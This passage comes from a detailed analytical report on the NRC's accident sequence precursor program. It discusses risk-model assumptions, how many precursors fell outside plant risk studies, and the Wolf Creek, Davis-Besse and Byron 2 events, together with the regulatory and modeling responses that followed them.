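Other assumptions may overstate the risk. As of December 2025, the standard models gave no credit for the portable equipment itself unless the analyst turned that credit on, and they left out spare sets even where the crew might have had time to use them. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has written guidance for licensees on claiming credit for this equipment. The NRC has commented on the guidance but not endorsed it.

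Human error is also a difficulty, because people who have misread a situation tend to keep misreading it. The NRC reminds analysts that the relief valve line at Three Mile Island stayed open for a long time even though new evidence appeared and new people arrived. Analysts now have to consider whether one mistaken belief could cause several errors. The advisory committee's fellows failed to do this when they cubed 0.3. Analysts should not normally put the probability of any single human failure below 1 in 100,000, however much time the crew has.

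### Disagreements over common causes

After one diesel fails, licensees often test the other, find that it works, and argue that the two did not share a fault. The NRC gives no credit for this, pointing out that common-cause failures are rare even after a first failure, so the second diesel would probably pass. In the worked example, diesel A has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing once B has failed.

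The NRC is right that a passed test is weak evidence, but if the shared fault would have shown up in the test, passing makes it less likely that the fault was there. Giving the test no weight is a decision about which facts to hold fixed, and probability theory doesn't require it. The decision is useful in practice because without it, licensees could argue away the common-cause risk after almost every failure of a single component.

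The size of the adjustment is also uncertain. Some SPAR models for sites with several reactors treat diesel generators at neighboring reactors as just as likely to fail from a shared cause as those at the same reactor, and these shared failures have dominated some results. Of the 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 that NRC staff reviewed, only about 10 percent involved similar components at different reactors. Until it has better data, the agency is telling analysts to multiply the relevant figures by 0.1.

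The models have no general allowance for causes of failure shared between systems. If the same defect disables valves in two systems, the analyst can mark those valves as failed, but the software will not raise the failure probability of similar valves in a third. The NRC accepts that this understates the risk and asks analysts to treat it as an uncertainty. The common-cause term covers unlisted shared causes only within a system, so someone usually has to think of a connection between systems before the model can account for it.

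Sources can disagree about even the basic facts of an event. The notice on Catawba describes the maintenance on diesel 2B as unplanned, but the NRC's *Catawba Nuclear Station Loss of Offsite Power Event* (1996), a summary from the same month, describes it as scheduled. In the program's 2024 list of significant precursors, the heading gives maintenance as the reason the diesel was unavailable, but the entry then describes a diesel that started and an output breaker that failed to close. In the worked example, treating diesel B as failed instead of out for planned maintenance would raise the CCDP from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 6 × 10⁻³.

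### Why successes keep their usual probability

The most basic objection is that the failure memory approach treats evidence unevenly. In the worked example, the analyst knows with equal certainty that diesel A started and that diesel B was unavailable. Yet the approach sets the probability that B is unavailable to 1 while giving A a 3 percent chance of failing.

Analysts cannot treat successes and failures entirely alike. If they held every success fixed as well as every failure, the CCDP would be zero for every event except an actual meltdown. The advisory committee had warned Udall that the probability of a past event depends on how broadly one defines it, and the failure memory approach is one way to define it. The approach also keeps analysts from mistaking luck for safety, as many people did with Davis-Besse in 1977.

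The rule is harder to defend when a success was due to more than luck. A crew may have fixed a problem quickly because it was easy to fix, and analysts should take that into account. The NRC compromises by letting them use the observed repair in their estimate without treating success as certain. They consider how long the repair took and what difficulties the crew had, then estimate how often a similar attempt would fail. Two analysts could reasonably judge the same repair differently, so the result is more useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate than as an exact figure.

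Leaving successes at their usual probability also makes the CCDP depend on the rest of the model, because the analyst takes only the failures that happened from the event and takes all the further failures needed for core damage from the event trees and fault trees. A path that the modelers left out adds nothing to the total, so the CCDP will tend to be too low for an event that came close to an accident nobody had modeled, unless the analyst notices the missing path and adds it.

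## How many precursors involved something the models lacked

NRC staff have occasionally reviewed several years of precursors and counted those whose initiating event or failure mode was not explicitly in a risk model of the plant. Published estimates of the share of these unmodeled precursors range from 15 to 30 percent.

In *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, Callan (1997) gave the NRC's commissioners an early estimate of how many precursors involved something the models lacked. Reyes (2004) gave them another in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, and the NRC's status paper of October 2005 updated that estimate. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report the highest figure in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* and attribute it to the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2010).

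| Precursors from | Unmodeled share | Model used for comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | About 15% | Individual plant examinations | Callan |
| Fiscal years 1994–2002 | About 20% | The plant's own PRA or individual plant examination | Reyes |
| Fiscal years 1993–2004 | About 26% | The plant's own PRA or individual plant examination | NRC, 2005 |
| 2000–2010 | 30% | "The NRC PSA models" | Wheatley and colleagues |

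Individual plant examinations (IPEs) are risk studies that licensees made of their own plants, mostly in the early 1990s, after the NRC asked them to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident.

The percentages are shares of precursors, so they exclude events below the precursor threshold. Callan names five events, which implies a total of about 33 precursors. Reyes lists 16 events and conditions, but several affected more than one reactor, and by then the staff counted a shared condition as one precursor for each reactor. Counted this way, the list contains 26 precursors out of roughly 110, a little more than the stated 20 percent. The 2005 paper covers 163 precursors, so 26 percent is about 42.

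The 30 percent figure is less certain because it is second-hand. Wheatley and colleagues say the comparison was with the NRC's own models, whereas the earlier papers used the licensees' studies, though they may have been paraphrasing loosely. Reyes reports that the NRC's models were less detailed than the licensees' and that, in checks at the plants, they captured 80 to 85 percent of the core damage frequency in the licensees' models, so a failure could be missing from the NRC's model of a plant but present in the licensee's. The period is also approximate, since the NRC released the 2010 paper only two weeks after that fiscal year ended.

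### What was missing

Reyes's list briefly describes each event. The table below sorts the 16 entries by what the plant's risk study seems to have lacked. Several of these classifications are matters of judgment.

| Plant and year | What happened or could have happened | What the study lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Creek, 1994 | Reactor coolant drained into a storage tank during hot shutdown | Initiating event |
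| Wolf Creek, 1996 | Ice formed on intake screens; the reactor tripped and the plant lost one train of essential cooling water | Initiating event |
| Cook 2, 1998 | A burst high-energy pipe in the turbine building could have disabled all the component cooling pumps | Initiating event |
| Cook 1 and 2, 1999 | Similar bursts could have disabled several kinds of safety equipment | Initiating event |
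| Oconee 1, 2 and 3, 1999 | Similar bursts could have disabled safety-related switchgear | Initiating event |
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3, 2000 | An earthquake could have broken a fire-system pipe and flooded the auxiliary building | Initiating event |
| Kewaunee, 2001 | A fire could have destroyed control cables for both shutdown trains | Initiating event |
| Haddam Neck, 1996 | After a large or medium pipe break, heat removal pumps might have had too little pressure at their inlets | Failure mode |
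| Oconee 1, 2 and 3, 1998 | Wrongly calibrated gauges would have kept operators from following the procedure for switching water sources | Failure mode |
| Prairie Island 1 and 2, 2000 | A loss of offsite power could have cut off lubrication to the cooling water pumps | Failure mode |
| Point Beach 1 and 2, 2002 | A loss of compressed air could have disabled every backup feedwater pump | Failure mode |
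| Callaway, 2002 | Debris from a decaying bladder in a water tank could have disabled every backup feedwater pump | Failure mode |
| Columbia, 2002 | Four safety systems used the same unreliable type of breaker | Failure mode |
| Harris, 2002 | Debris in suction lines could have disabled a heat removal pump and a containment spray pump | Failure mode |
| LaSalle 1 and 2, 1996 | Concrete sealant fouled the cooling water systems | A high enough probability |
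| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Cracked nozzles and a degraded vessel head could have caused a leak, and the emergency sump and injection pumps might have failed | A high enough probability |

The ice at Wolf Creek was frazil, a slush of fine crystals that forms in very cold moving water and sticks to whatever it touches. When the plant lost one train of essential cooling water, its steam-driven backup feedwater pump was also unavailable. The CCDP was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, the second highest of 1996 after Catawba's.

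At LaSalle, sealant injected into the concrete of a service water tunnel got into the cooling water. Callan described this as a cause that could make failures more likely than the IPEs had assumed, but Reyes listed it among events that the plant's study had not explicitly modeled. Both descriptions are fair, because a model can include blocked cooling water without mentioning sealant. An analyst could call the sealant either a new failure mode or an unusual cause of an old one.

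Davis-Besse is also hard to classify. Risk studies routinely include leaks of reactor coolant, but the damage to the vessel head made a leak much more likely than the plant's study assumed. The possible blockage of the sump could equally count as a missing failure mode. Callan's examples for 1994–1996 included an event in which a relief valve failed to close and a strainer also failed, but this event is not on Reyes's list. The number of unmodeled precursors therefore depends partly on how specifically the staff describe a failure and what they count as missing from the models.

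Most of the gaps were missing connections between familiar pieces of equipment. In at least ten of the 16 entries, a single cause could have disabled several things at once. At Point Beach, for example, the backup feedwater pumps needed a minimum flow of water to avoid damage, and when the main flow was low, valves kept water moving by opening a recirculation line. Those valves closed if the plant lost compressed air, which could have destroyed the pumps. The relief valves on the reactor's cooling circuit also depended on compressed air, so the crew might have lost the fallback of injecting water and letting it out through the relief valves. WASH-1400 similarly missed the link between losses of feedwater and the relief valve at B&W plants.

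Only the two Wolf Creek events and the fouling at LaSalle involved an actual initiating event. The other 13 entries were degraded conditions, which people typically find through tests, inspections or engineering reviews. So most of the evidence about coverage came from people looking for faults before an accident sequence began.

### Why the figures do not show a trend

The rise in the shares from 15 to 30 percent is weak evidence that the models were getting worse or that plants were failing in more unusual ways. The periods overlap, so many of the same precursors appear in more than one count. The 1994–1996 figure also rests on only five events, so the underlying share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5 to 30 percent.

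The program also began to look at more kinds of events. Until about 2000, analysts screened out conditions that could have led to an internal fire or flood, a high-energy pipe break, or damage from an earthquake or tornado. They also reviewed only licensee event reports, whereas three of the entries on Reyes's list came from inspection reports. The NRC's 2005 paper attributes 23 of the precursors from fiscal years 1997 to 2004 to the wider scope.

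That change would have raised the unmodeled share, because plant risk studies often left out these hazards. Fires, floods and pipe breaks make up 10 of the 26 precursors on Reyes's list. Without them, the unmodeled share falls to about 16 percent, close to Callan's figure for 1994–1996.

No one counted such precursors in earlier decades, but the figures might have been higher. Analysts used to set some events aside as "impractical to analyze", either because they lacked information or because they could not reasonably fit the event into a PRA. They put about 25 percent of the events in the program's database for 1969–1994 in this category, according to Reyes, but only two later events.

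Classifying events differently could also change the share a lot. Reyes lists the cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse, but ten other reactors had found similar cracks between late 2000 and early 2002. The staff expected the cracks at all ten to be precursors and were still working out how often such cracks would lead to failure. Reyes left them off the list, perhaps because the damage at Davis-Besse was much worse. Including them would raise the share for 1994–2002 to about a third.

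In a passage about first-of-a-kind events that require new models or methods, Reyes also mentions that the program had historically encountered about two complex analyses a year. With 12 or 13 precursors a year, that is roughly 16 percent. A complex analysis need not involve anything missing from the plant's own PRA, so this is a different measure, but it supports the view that unmodeled precursors were common throughout and not obviously becoming more common.

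### Shares of events and shares of risk

If 20 percent of precursors are unmodeled, it does not follow that the models miss 20 percent of the risk. Suppose there are ten precursors in a year. Eight fit the models and have a probability of 10⁻⁵ each, and two do not fit and have a probability of 10⁻⁶ each. The unmodeled share of the summed probability is:

(2 × 10⁻⁶) / (8 × 10⁻⁵ + 2 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2 percent

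If the two unmodeled precursors each had a probability of 10⁻³, they would still make up 20 percent of the events but 96 percent of the sum of the probabilities.

The real probabilities on Reyes's list range from about 10⁻⁶ at Prairie Island to a preliminary 6 × 10⁻³ at Davis-Besse. In 1996, three of the 11 precursors (27 percent) were unmodeled, but they contributed only about 13 percent of the summed probability because Catawba dominated the total. In 1994, one unmodeled precursor, at Wolf Creek, contributed roughly nine-tenths of the summed probability.

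Over a longer period, the unmodeled precursors look more important than they do in a simple count. The NRC's index for fiscal years 1993 to 2004 adds up the probabilities of all the precursors, counting a lasting condition once for each year it existed. The compressed-air flaw at the two Point Beach reactors and the pipe-break problem at the two Cook reactors, counted as four precursors, made up 47 percent of the total. The three significant precursors, at Wolf Creek, Catawba and Davis-Besse, made up another 27 percent.

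Six of those seven precursors, all but Catawba, are on Reyes's list of unmodeled events. So six unmodeled precursors out of 163 accounted for nearly 70 percent of the index. Counting each condition only once lowers their share, but it is still at least 45 percent.

Even these percentages do not measure how much risk the models missed. For a degraded condition, ΔCDP is fairly close to what the plant's risk study left out, because it is the extra risk on top of the usual level. For an initiating event, the missing risk is the CCDP multiplied by the event's frequency, which is hard to estimate from a single occurrence. If ice like that at Wolf Creek comes once in 1,000 reactor-years, leaving it out lowers the estimated core damage frequency by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is negligible beside the average IPE estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. If it comes to one plant every ten winters, leaving it out lowers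 that plant's estimate by 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or a third of the average estimate. None of these calculations include missing sequences that have produced no precursors.

### Whether the gaps needed to be modeled

Reyes cautions that an unmodeled precursor does not necessarily need explicit modeling, although it could offer lessons for later revisions of the PRA. The 2005 paper repeats this.

This is clearly right for some entries on the list. A PRA doesn't need a basic event for concrete sealant in a tunnel, because the same accident is unlikely to happen again and a realistic failure rate for blocked cooling water would cover it. The lubrication problem at Prairie Island had a ΔCDP of about 10⁻⁶, one-sixtieth of the average annual core damage probability in the IPEs. Including every problem of that size would make a PRA harder to use and barely more accurate.

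Point Beach is a harder case. The compressed-air flaw had existed since the plant was built and had a ΔCDP of 7 × 10⁻⁴ at each reactor. Because ASP analysts count at most one year of exposure, the flaw added roughly that much risk per year. That is more than ten times the average IPE estimate, and the Lewis Committee had regarded a factor of two as significant. There was little reason to model the flaw once the licensee had fixed the valves, but for decades the plant had been far more dangerous than its risk study would have suggested.

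Adding the compressed-air valves to a fault tree would not have revealed two other problems, both involving debris. In October 2002, 11 months after the first discovery at Point Beach, another flaw turned up in the same recirculation lines. Debris could clog the lines' orifices, small openings that restrict the flow, when the pumps drew water from their backup source. As with the first flaw, all the pumps could have failed, and the ΔCDP was 4 × 10⁻⁴ at one of the two reactors. At Callaway, the debris problem that threatened every backup feedwater pump had come to light four days after the first discovery at Point Beach.

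A better remedy for flaws like these is a common-cause probability high enough to cover causes that nobody has listed. Modelers can check whether it is high enough by comparing it with how often such flaws turn up, but not by examining the fault tree. This is a good reason to keep counting unmodeled precursors even if none of them is worth modeling individually. The usual common-cause term would not have been enough for the unreliable breakers at Columbia, because those breakers served four different systems.

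The case for explicit modeling is stronger for pipe breaks. Three of the 16 entries involved high-energy pipes in turbine buildings, and they came from two sites within about two years. Other plants have similar pipes, and an engineer can walk through the building and note what a burst would hit, so modelers could describe this class of accident in advance.

More hidden design errors can also be expected, although nobody knows what the next one will be. Half of the degraded conditions that became precursors in fiscal years 1997 to 2004 had begun before that period. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, published in 2013, reports that 27 percent of precursors in fiscal years 2003 to 2012 involved conditions that had lasted a decade or more. Of these, 42 percent dated from the plant's construction. A PRA that assumes the plant was built as designed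 and that the design works will miss such errors until someone finds them.

### Earlier comparisons and the end of the counts

ASP analysts had compared events with risk models before anyone published these percentages. The paper *The Accident Sequence Precursor program* covers the events of 1984 and 1985. In boiling water reactors, the main accident sequences associated with the significant events were reasonably consistent with PRA estimates. In pressurized water reactors, small coolant leaks did not contribute, although PRAs had predicted that they would and they had done so in earlier events.

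The mismatch in 1984–85 was thus something in the models that was missing from the events. Two years is too short to conclude that the models overrated small leaks. Comparing the main sequences is also a looser test than checking each precursor against its own plant's PRA, because the overall pattern can agree even when several events do not fit.

A study the NRC published in 1997 reviewed the events of 1982 and 1983. Analysts went through more than 2,100 licensee event reports and identified 109 precursors, and Callan reported that the work had revealed no new issues. This is weak evidence that the models were complete in the early 1980s, because by 1997 the industry had probably learned of many of the same problems from other events.

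The NRC seems to have stopped publishing the unmodeled share between 2010 and 2013. In 2007, the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* still listed a partial check on the main accident scenarios in PRAs as one of the program's objectives. By October 2013, the objective was a partial validation of "the current state of practice in risk assessment", and the staff had switched to comparing the year's precursors with the industry's PRA standard, looking for aspects of the events on which the standard gave no guidance. They found no inadequacy, even though the precursors for fiscal year 2012 included a loss of usable power at Byron 2 that the NRC called unique.

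This test is much easier for the models to pass. The standard sets out what kinds of thing modelers should consider, and a licensee can follow it and still overlook a particular valve, pipe or breaker. For example, if the standard covers common-cause failures in general, the compressed-air flaw at Point Beach would probably not count as a gap in the standard, although it was a gap in the plant's risk study.

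The 2024 annual report's statement that the past decade had revealed no new component failure modes or mechanisms has the same weakness. Most of the entries on Reyes's list would probably not have contradicted it. Valves that close without air, suction lines that clog and breakers that fail are familiar component failures, but the plants' studies lacked the cause that could produce several of them together. The unmodeled share may well have fallen since 2010, as the NRC has added earthquakes and high winds to its models and plants have corrected old design errors. But the statement would still be true if three in ten precursors involved a connection missing from the plant's PRA.

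## Three events the models could not readily represent, and what changed afterwards

An unmodeled precursor shows where a risk model is incomplete, but someone still has to estimate how serious the event was and decide what to change. In the 1990s, analysts often could not make that estimate. In the ASP program's report on 1994 events, Belles, Cletcher and colleagues (1995) listed nine precursors and another 12 potentially significant events that they considered impractical to analyze.

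Analysts produced risk estimates for Wolf Creek in 1994, Davis-Besse in 2002 and Byron 2 in 2012. Each time they had to add something important that the standard models lacked, and the result depended heavily on what they added. The NRC acted on all three events, but mostly before the precursor analysis was available.

### Wolf Creek, 1994

At 4 a.m. on 17 September 1994, the Wolf Creek reactor in Kansas was about 28 hours into a shutdown for refueling. Its coolant was still at 300°F and 340 pounds per square inch. One train of the residual heat removal system was cooling the core, and operators were preparing the other, train B. Leaking valves had diluted train B's water, lowering its concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. To restore the concentration, the operators planned to circulate the water through the refueling water storage tank, which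 also supplies the emergency injection pumps.

An operator went to open a valve on the line to the tank. About three feet away, an electrician was working on a valve in train A and asked the control room to close and reopen it for a test. Neither realized that with both valves open, coolant could flow straight from the reactor to the tank. About 9,200 gallons did, and the tank overflowed. The operator reported loud noises in the pipes, a relief supervisor worked out where the water was going, and the crew closed the train A valve after 66 seconds. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-03* (1995), the shift supervisor had recognized beforehand that water could escape this way, but had not made sure the valve to the tank was tagged or padlocked.

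The leak could have disabled the emergency pumps needed to respond to it. At Wolf Creek these pumps all draw water from the tank through one 24-inch pipe. Water at 300°F turns partly to steam when its pressure drops, and steam in that pipe could have ruined the pumps. Belles and colleagues report that the coolant could have drained to the level of the main pipes in as little as three minutes, and that the core could have begun to uncover after 30. Steam would also have escaped through the tank's vent, bypassing the containment building. The temperature is therefore essential to understanding the event, but the NRC's 2024 program description lists the plant as in cold shutdown, whereas the notice and the original analysis list it as in hot shutdown.

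The year's other eight precursors all involved reactors at power, and the analysts used the program's new models for them. For Wolf Creek they built a short calculation around the crew. They treated the first three minutes as a period in which operators would follow familiar rules, took the crew's actual response time as typical, and put the chance of failing to stop the leak at 0.06. In the next 27 minutes the crew would have faced a confusing situation with no rule to follow, and the analysts put the chance of failure at 0.05. The chance of failing in both periods is:

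0.06 × 0.05 = 3.0 × 10⁻³

The crew might also have stopped the leak after three minutes but before 30. The analysts assumed that the injection pumps would have been useless by then. Because the plant's relief valves later turned out not to work, they also assumed that the crew could not have lowered the pressure enough to use the residual heat removal pumps. That left reflux cooling, in which steam from the boiling core condenses in the steam generators and runs back down. They gave the equipment for this a 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, which adds very little:

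0.06 × 0.95 × 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

The published result was 3.0 × 10⁻³. However, the figure for reflux cooling covers only whether the equipment would have run. The analysts left open whether the method would have cooled the core under those conditions. If it would not have, the same calculation gives 0.06, 20 times the published result. But the licensee later estimated that the crew had about five minutes before the coolant drained to the main pipes and nearly an hour before the core uncovered, which would lower both chances of failure. Either of these would probably change the result more than any refinement of the plant's fault trees.

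The NRC responded quickly to the event. Staff reviewed it at the site in November 1994, and the regional office met the licensee in December to discuss apparent violations (NRC, *Enforcement Conference Documentation*, 1995). The information notice went to all licensees in January 1995, although it required no action. The precursor analysis did not come out until December 1995.

The staff then drafted a generic letter, which can require licensees to answer questions. Callan (1998), in *Proposed NRC Generic Letter 98-xx, Loss of Reactor Coolant Inventory*, called the event a vulnerability "that was not recognized earlier". But he cited an NRC count of 19 events in which reactor coolant had gone to the storage tank, and an NRC office had described six such events in 1987. Operators at the Braidwood plant in Illinois had transferred more than 9,000 gallons in 1990. So the NRC knew that operators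 sometimes drained coolant into the tank by mistake, but it had apparently not appreciated that hot coolant could disable all the emergency pumps at once.

Licensees and the Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the draft letter, saying that licensees had already tightened their controls and that listing every dangerous combination of valves would take enormous effort for little benefit. The staff responded by citing the precursor result, the highest of 1994. Of the three events, this is the clearest case of someone using a precursor result to defend a regulatory action. The staff still weakened the letter. Licensees had to find out whether their pumps shared a vulnerable supply and report it if so, but could keep the description of their controls on file. They had 180 days to respond instead of 120, and the letter did not require them to change any equipment.

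The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had urged the NRC to issue the letter promptly, writing in *Proposed Final Generic Letter* (1997) that three years was too long for an event of this significance. The NRC issued the letter on 28 May 1998, three years and eight months after the event, and Wolf Creek's owner replied that October in *Response to NRC Generic Letter 98-02* (1998).

The committee also asked the staff to reassess the risk of hot shutdown. Preliminary studies for the NRC had found that it contributed little of the risk from low-power and shutdown operation, but the committee thought that Wolf Creek and other events pointed to a higher risk. Checking models against events should prompt this kind of reassessment, but the models changed slowly. In November 2004, Reyes reported shutdown SPAR models for three lead plants, and the NRC's status paper of October 2005 reported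 11. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) lists the models as they stood in April 2013. The label of the Davis-Besse model ends in "SD", apparently for shutdown, but the label of the Wolf Creek model does not. If the labels are complete, Wolf Creek still had no shutdown model 18 years after its event.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

The 2002 precursor at Davis-Besse was a set of faults found on different dates, none of which had started an accident sequence. Coolant had leaked through cracks in the nozzles where the control rod drives enter the reactor vessel, and its boric acid had corroded the steel of the vessel head. Unqualified coatings (paint that might peel off in an accident) and other debris could have clogged the emergency sump, where leaked coolant collects. A design flaw could also have damaged the high-pressure injection pumps when they recirculated water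 from the sump.

These faults were much more dangerous together than separately. If the vessel head had given way, the injection pumps would first have used water from the storage tank, and then the plant would have depended on the sump. In simplified form, and leaving out leaks elsewhere:

ΔCDP ≈ P(the vessel head leaks) × P(recirculation fails, given the leak)

A clogged sump matters only if a leak occurs that requires the sump, and a plant with a working sump and pumps can usually survive a leak. The NRC's inspection process is poorly suited to this kind of combination, but the precursor program could analyze the faults as a single event.

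The existing models covered leaks, but analysts could not use them to estimate the probability of a leak from this corroded vessel head. The NRC's research office had a laboratory characterize the damaged material and used the results in analytical models of how the head might fail. Analysts combined the resulting leak probability with the problems in the sump and pumps and arrived at a score of 6 × 10⁻³. No precursor had scored higher since 1985, although one at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina had equaled it in 1991.

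The work took much longer than the program's goal of 4 to 12 months. The staff sent out a preliminary analysis for review in September 2004, about two and a half years after the discovery, and issued the final version in March 2005. The analyses of the ten other reactors with cracked nozzles had to wait for it, and the staff were still working on them in October 2005.

By the time the preliminary result appeared, others had already made the main safety decisions. The NRC had ordered regular inspections of vessel heads in February 2003, and Davis-Besse had restarted with a replacement head in March 2004. The calculation was more clearly useful for measuring the agency's own performance. The NRC's target allowed for one significant precursor a year in 2004 and none in fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Reyes does not attribute the change to Davis-Besse, but the event was the only potentially significant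 precursor he reported for fiscal years 2001 to 2004.

At about this time, the program began working on potentially significant precursors as soon as someone identified them, and started writing a simplified procedure for using expert judgment when data on a failure are scarce. These changes look like responses to the slow Davis-Besse analysis, but neither Reyes nor the 2005 paper gives that as the reason, and the program was trying to speed up its work generally.

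The 2005 paper also reports an interim shutdown model for Davis-Besse. This was not necessarily a response to the event, because the damaged vessel head was mainly a danger while the reactor was at power, and a shutdown model would have done little to represent that. Once a plant is repaired, its model can reasonably use the usual leak frequency again. The event also showed that several serious faults in different systems can go unnoticed at the same plant, which is harder to model.

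### Byron 2, 2012

Electricity reaches a nuclear plant on three conductors, or phases, and large motors need all three to run properly. On 30 January 2012, Byron 2 in Illinois lost one phase of its supply. The remaining phases kept enough voltage on the safety buses that the protective relays did not register a loss of supply, so the diesel generators did not take over automatically. The reactor tripped, and the safety equipment had no usable power.

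Operators diagnosed the problem and had the diesels supplying the buses within eight minutes. Grid power did not return to both buses for about 34 hours. The NRC's 2013 report on precursor trends calls this loss of offsite power unique because operators had to act before the plant could use its emergency power.

A standard event tree for loss of offsite power starts with the grid supply gone and then branches on whether the diesels start and run. The Byron event did not fit this tree well, because the faulty supply was still connected and the diesels were sound. The analysts modeled it as a loss of offsite power in which the crew had to restore emergency power before the station batteries ran down. They allowed for the possibility that the crew would fail, and calculated a CCDP of 1 × 10⁻⁴.

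The main uncertainty at Byron, as at Wolf Creek, was whether operators would understand an unfamiliar situation in time. Byron's score was 30 times lower than Wolf Creek's, probably because its crew had sound diesels and much more time. But a single eight-minute diagnosis by one crew isn't enough to estimate how often other crews would miss the problem.

On 27 July 2012, less than six months after the event, the NRC issued Bulletin 2012-01, *Design Vulnerabilities in Electric Power System*, to ask licensees how their plants would detect and respond to an open phase. The weakness mattered well beyond Byron because other plants had similar relays. In 2013 the industry committed to installing equipment to detect the fault. This response was much faster than the generic letter after Wolf Creek.

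The precursor program did not publish its results for that fiscal year until 2013. Risk analysis may still have influenced the bulletin, because the NRC normally makes a rapid risk estimate within days of a serious event to decide what kind of inspection to carry out. That estimate uses the same SPAR models but is part of a different program.

It is unclear what the event changed in the models. Schroeder and colleagues mark Byron's model as nonstandard in how it treats the switchyard and losses of offsite power that follow a reactor trip. They do not say why, and other plants' models had nonstandard features too. The NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* for fiscal year 2015 mentions expanded electrical detail in some models but does not mention open phases.

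### How the SPAR models grew

The SPAR models grew out of the two sets of simplified event trees that precursor analysts used in the early 1980s. By the time the program analyzed the events of 1994, it had event trees for eight classes of plant, linked to fault trees for individual plants. A laboratory in Idaho had just converted these models to new software, and the analysts at Oak Ridge found errors when they ran events through them. They corrected the errors they thought would substantially affect their results, but lacked the resources to work out the effect of the rest.

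By late 2004, the NRC had 72 models of plants at full power and had checked all of them during site visits. In fiscal year 2015, it had 75 models covering the 99 operating reactors. By then, the agency was also using the models to grade inspection findings and decide how to respond to new events.

Adding other hazards took longer. A development plan from August 2000 called for models of shutdown, fires, floods and earthquakes. Fifteen years later, only 22 of the 75 models included internal fires and external hazards, and 18 of those relied largely on licensees' older studies. The NRC blamed that year's slow progress on tight budgets and competing work. By 2020, every model included earthquakes and high winds, and analysts now add the risk from both to the ΔCDP of every degraded condition. Most models still lacked internal fires or floods in 2024.

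If the NRC had set its priorities by precursors, it would probably have modeled fires and floods sooner. Reyes's list of unmodeled precursors includes the fire risk at Kewaunee and the flood risk at Oconee, but nothing involving high winds. Practical difficulties may explain the order better, since licensees' detailed fire models contain thousands of sequences, and NRC staff have to combine many of them before a model is usable.

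The staff had begun building earthquakes into the models by 2004, so later events cannot have been the original reason for doing so, though they may have added some urgency. In August 2011 an earthquake cut off offsite power to both reactors at North Anna in Virginia, and the CCDP at Unit 1 was 3 × 10⁻⁴. External events caused seven precursors involving a loss of offsite power in fiscal year 2011, compared with five in the other nine years from 2003 to 2012 combined.

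### Which model changes came from events

An analyst who changes a plant's model for one analysis can also request a permanent change, and the SPAR program logs and tracks these requests. They can cover missing support systems, interactions between failures, and recovery actions that the model does not credit. The table shows where some of the main changes came from.

| Change to the SPAR models | When | What prompted it |
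|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the full-power models | By October 2005 | Comparisons with licensees' PRAs, a trial of new performance indicators, and feedback from users |
| Limited changes to about 30 models | Fiscal year 2015 | Particular precursor analyses or inspection findings |
| Major updates to six models | Fiscal year 2015 | New plant equipment, such as blackout generators, and a need for more electrical detail |
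| High-priority improvements from peer review | By August 2015 | A 2010 review of two representative models |
| New models of support-system failures that start accidents | By the end of fiscal year 2015 | Joint work with the Electric Power Research Institute and the 2010 peer review |
| Earthquakes in every model | By December 2017 | The NRC's long-term development plan |

The roughly 30 limited changes are the best evidence that analyzing events improves the models. The NRC says it normally makes such changes to represent features of an event that a base PRA would not capture, or because follow-up work showed how the plant really operates. But the count covers both precursor analyses and inspection findings, and the NRC does not report how many changes filled a gap in coverage or how many it also made to other plants' models.

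Much of the other work compared one model with another. Such comparisons are useful when a licensee's PRA includes something that the NRC's model lacks, but they can't reveal a failure that both leave out. The events at Wolf Creek and Byron exposed weaknesses that other plants shared, and comparing their models might not have revealed them.

The work on support systems shows why it is hard to assign credit for changes to the models. A failure of cooling water or compressed air can trip the reactor and also disable equipment needed after the trip. The compressed-air flaw at Point Beach involved a connection of this kind, so the new models may help with a problem that precursors had exposed. However, Schroeder and colleagues describe the work as a way to resolve technical issues that strongly affect the core damage frequencies in NRC and industry models. Operating experience gave little direct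 evidence of how often these failures happen. The NRC's data on initiating events included no complete loss of service water and only one possible loss of component cooling water, so the modelers estimated the frequencies with fault trees. Their estimates were typically higher than the industry's.

The NRC has limited capacity to revise the models, even when analysts know what needs fixing. Its goal was 10 to 12 major updates a year, but it completed six in fiscal year 2015. Updating all 75 models would take about seven years at the intended rate and more than 12 at six a year.

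### Whether the lessons reach plants and regulators

The NRC sends finished precursor analyses to the licensees concerned, which can use them in their own programs for learning from experience. It publishes the detailed analyses of events that fall just short of the threshold but does not send them to the licensees, which saves effort. However, an unusual event with a low probability can be just as informative about what a model lacks.

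The program used to have a separate category for such cases. For 1994, Belles and colleagues described nine "interesting" events that were not precursors but gave insight into unusual failure modes. In one, at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey, the pressurizer filled completely with water, and its relief valves then operated more than 300 times. The 2024 program description has no equivalent category, so analysts who want to record a strange but low-scoring event for the modelers have to use the ordinary feedback process or a rejected analysis.

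Precursor results have sometimes reached regulators in time to inform a decision. After the blackout of August 2003 in the northeastern United States, analysts finished all eight related precursor analyses within four months of receiving the event reports. The NRC used the results in its plan for addressing the reliability of the electrical grid. The blackout had already made the grid an obvious concern, but the analyses could show how much it mattered to the risk of core damage.

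Analysis can also reveal a danger that is not obvious from the event itself. In 2010, a failed valve disabled one loop of the residual heat removal system at Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama. The inspection analysis, which the precursor program adopted, found that the greatest danger was a fire. Under the plant's fire procedures, operators would cut off power to much of their own equipment, which raised the risk from the failed valve by a factor of 10 to 100.

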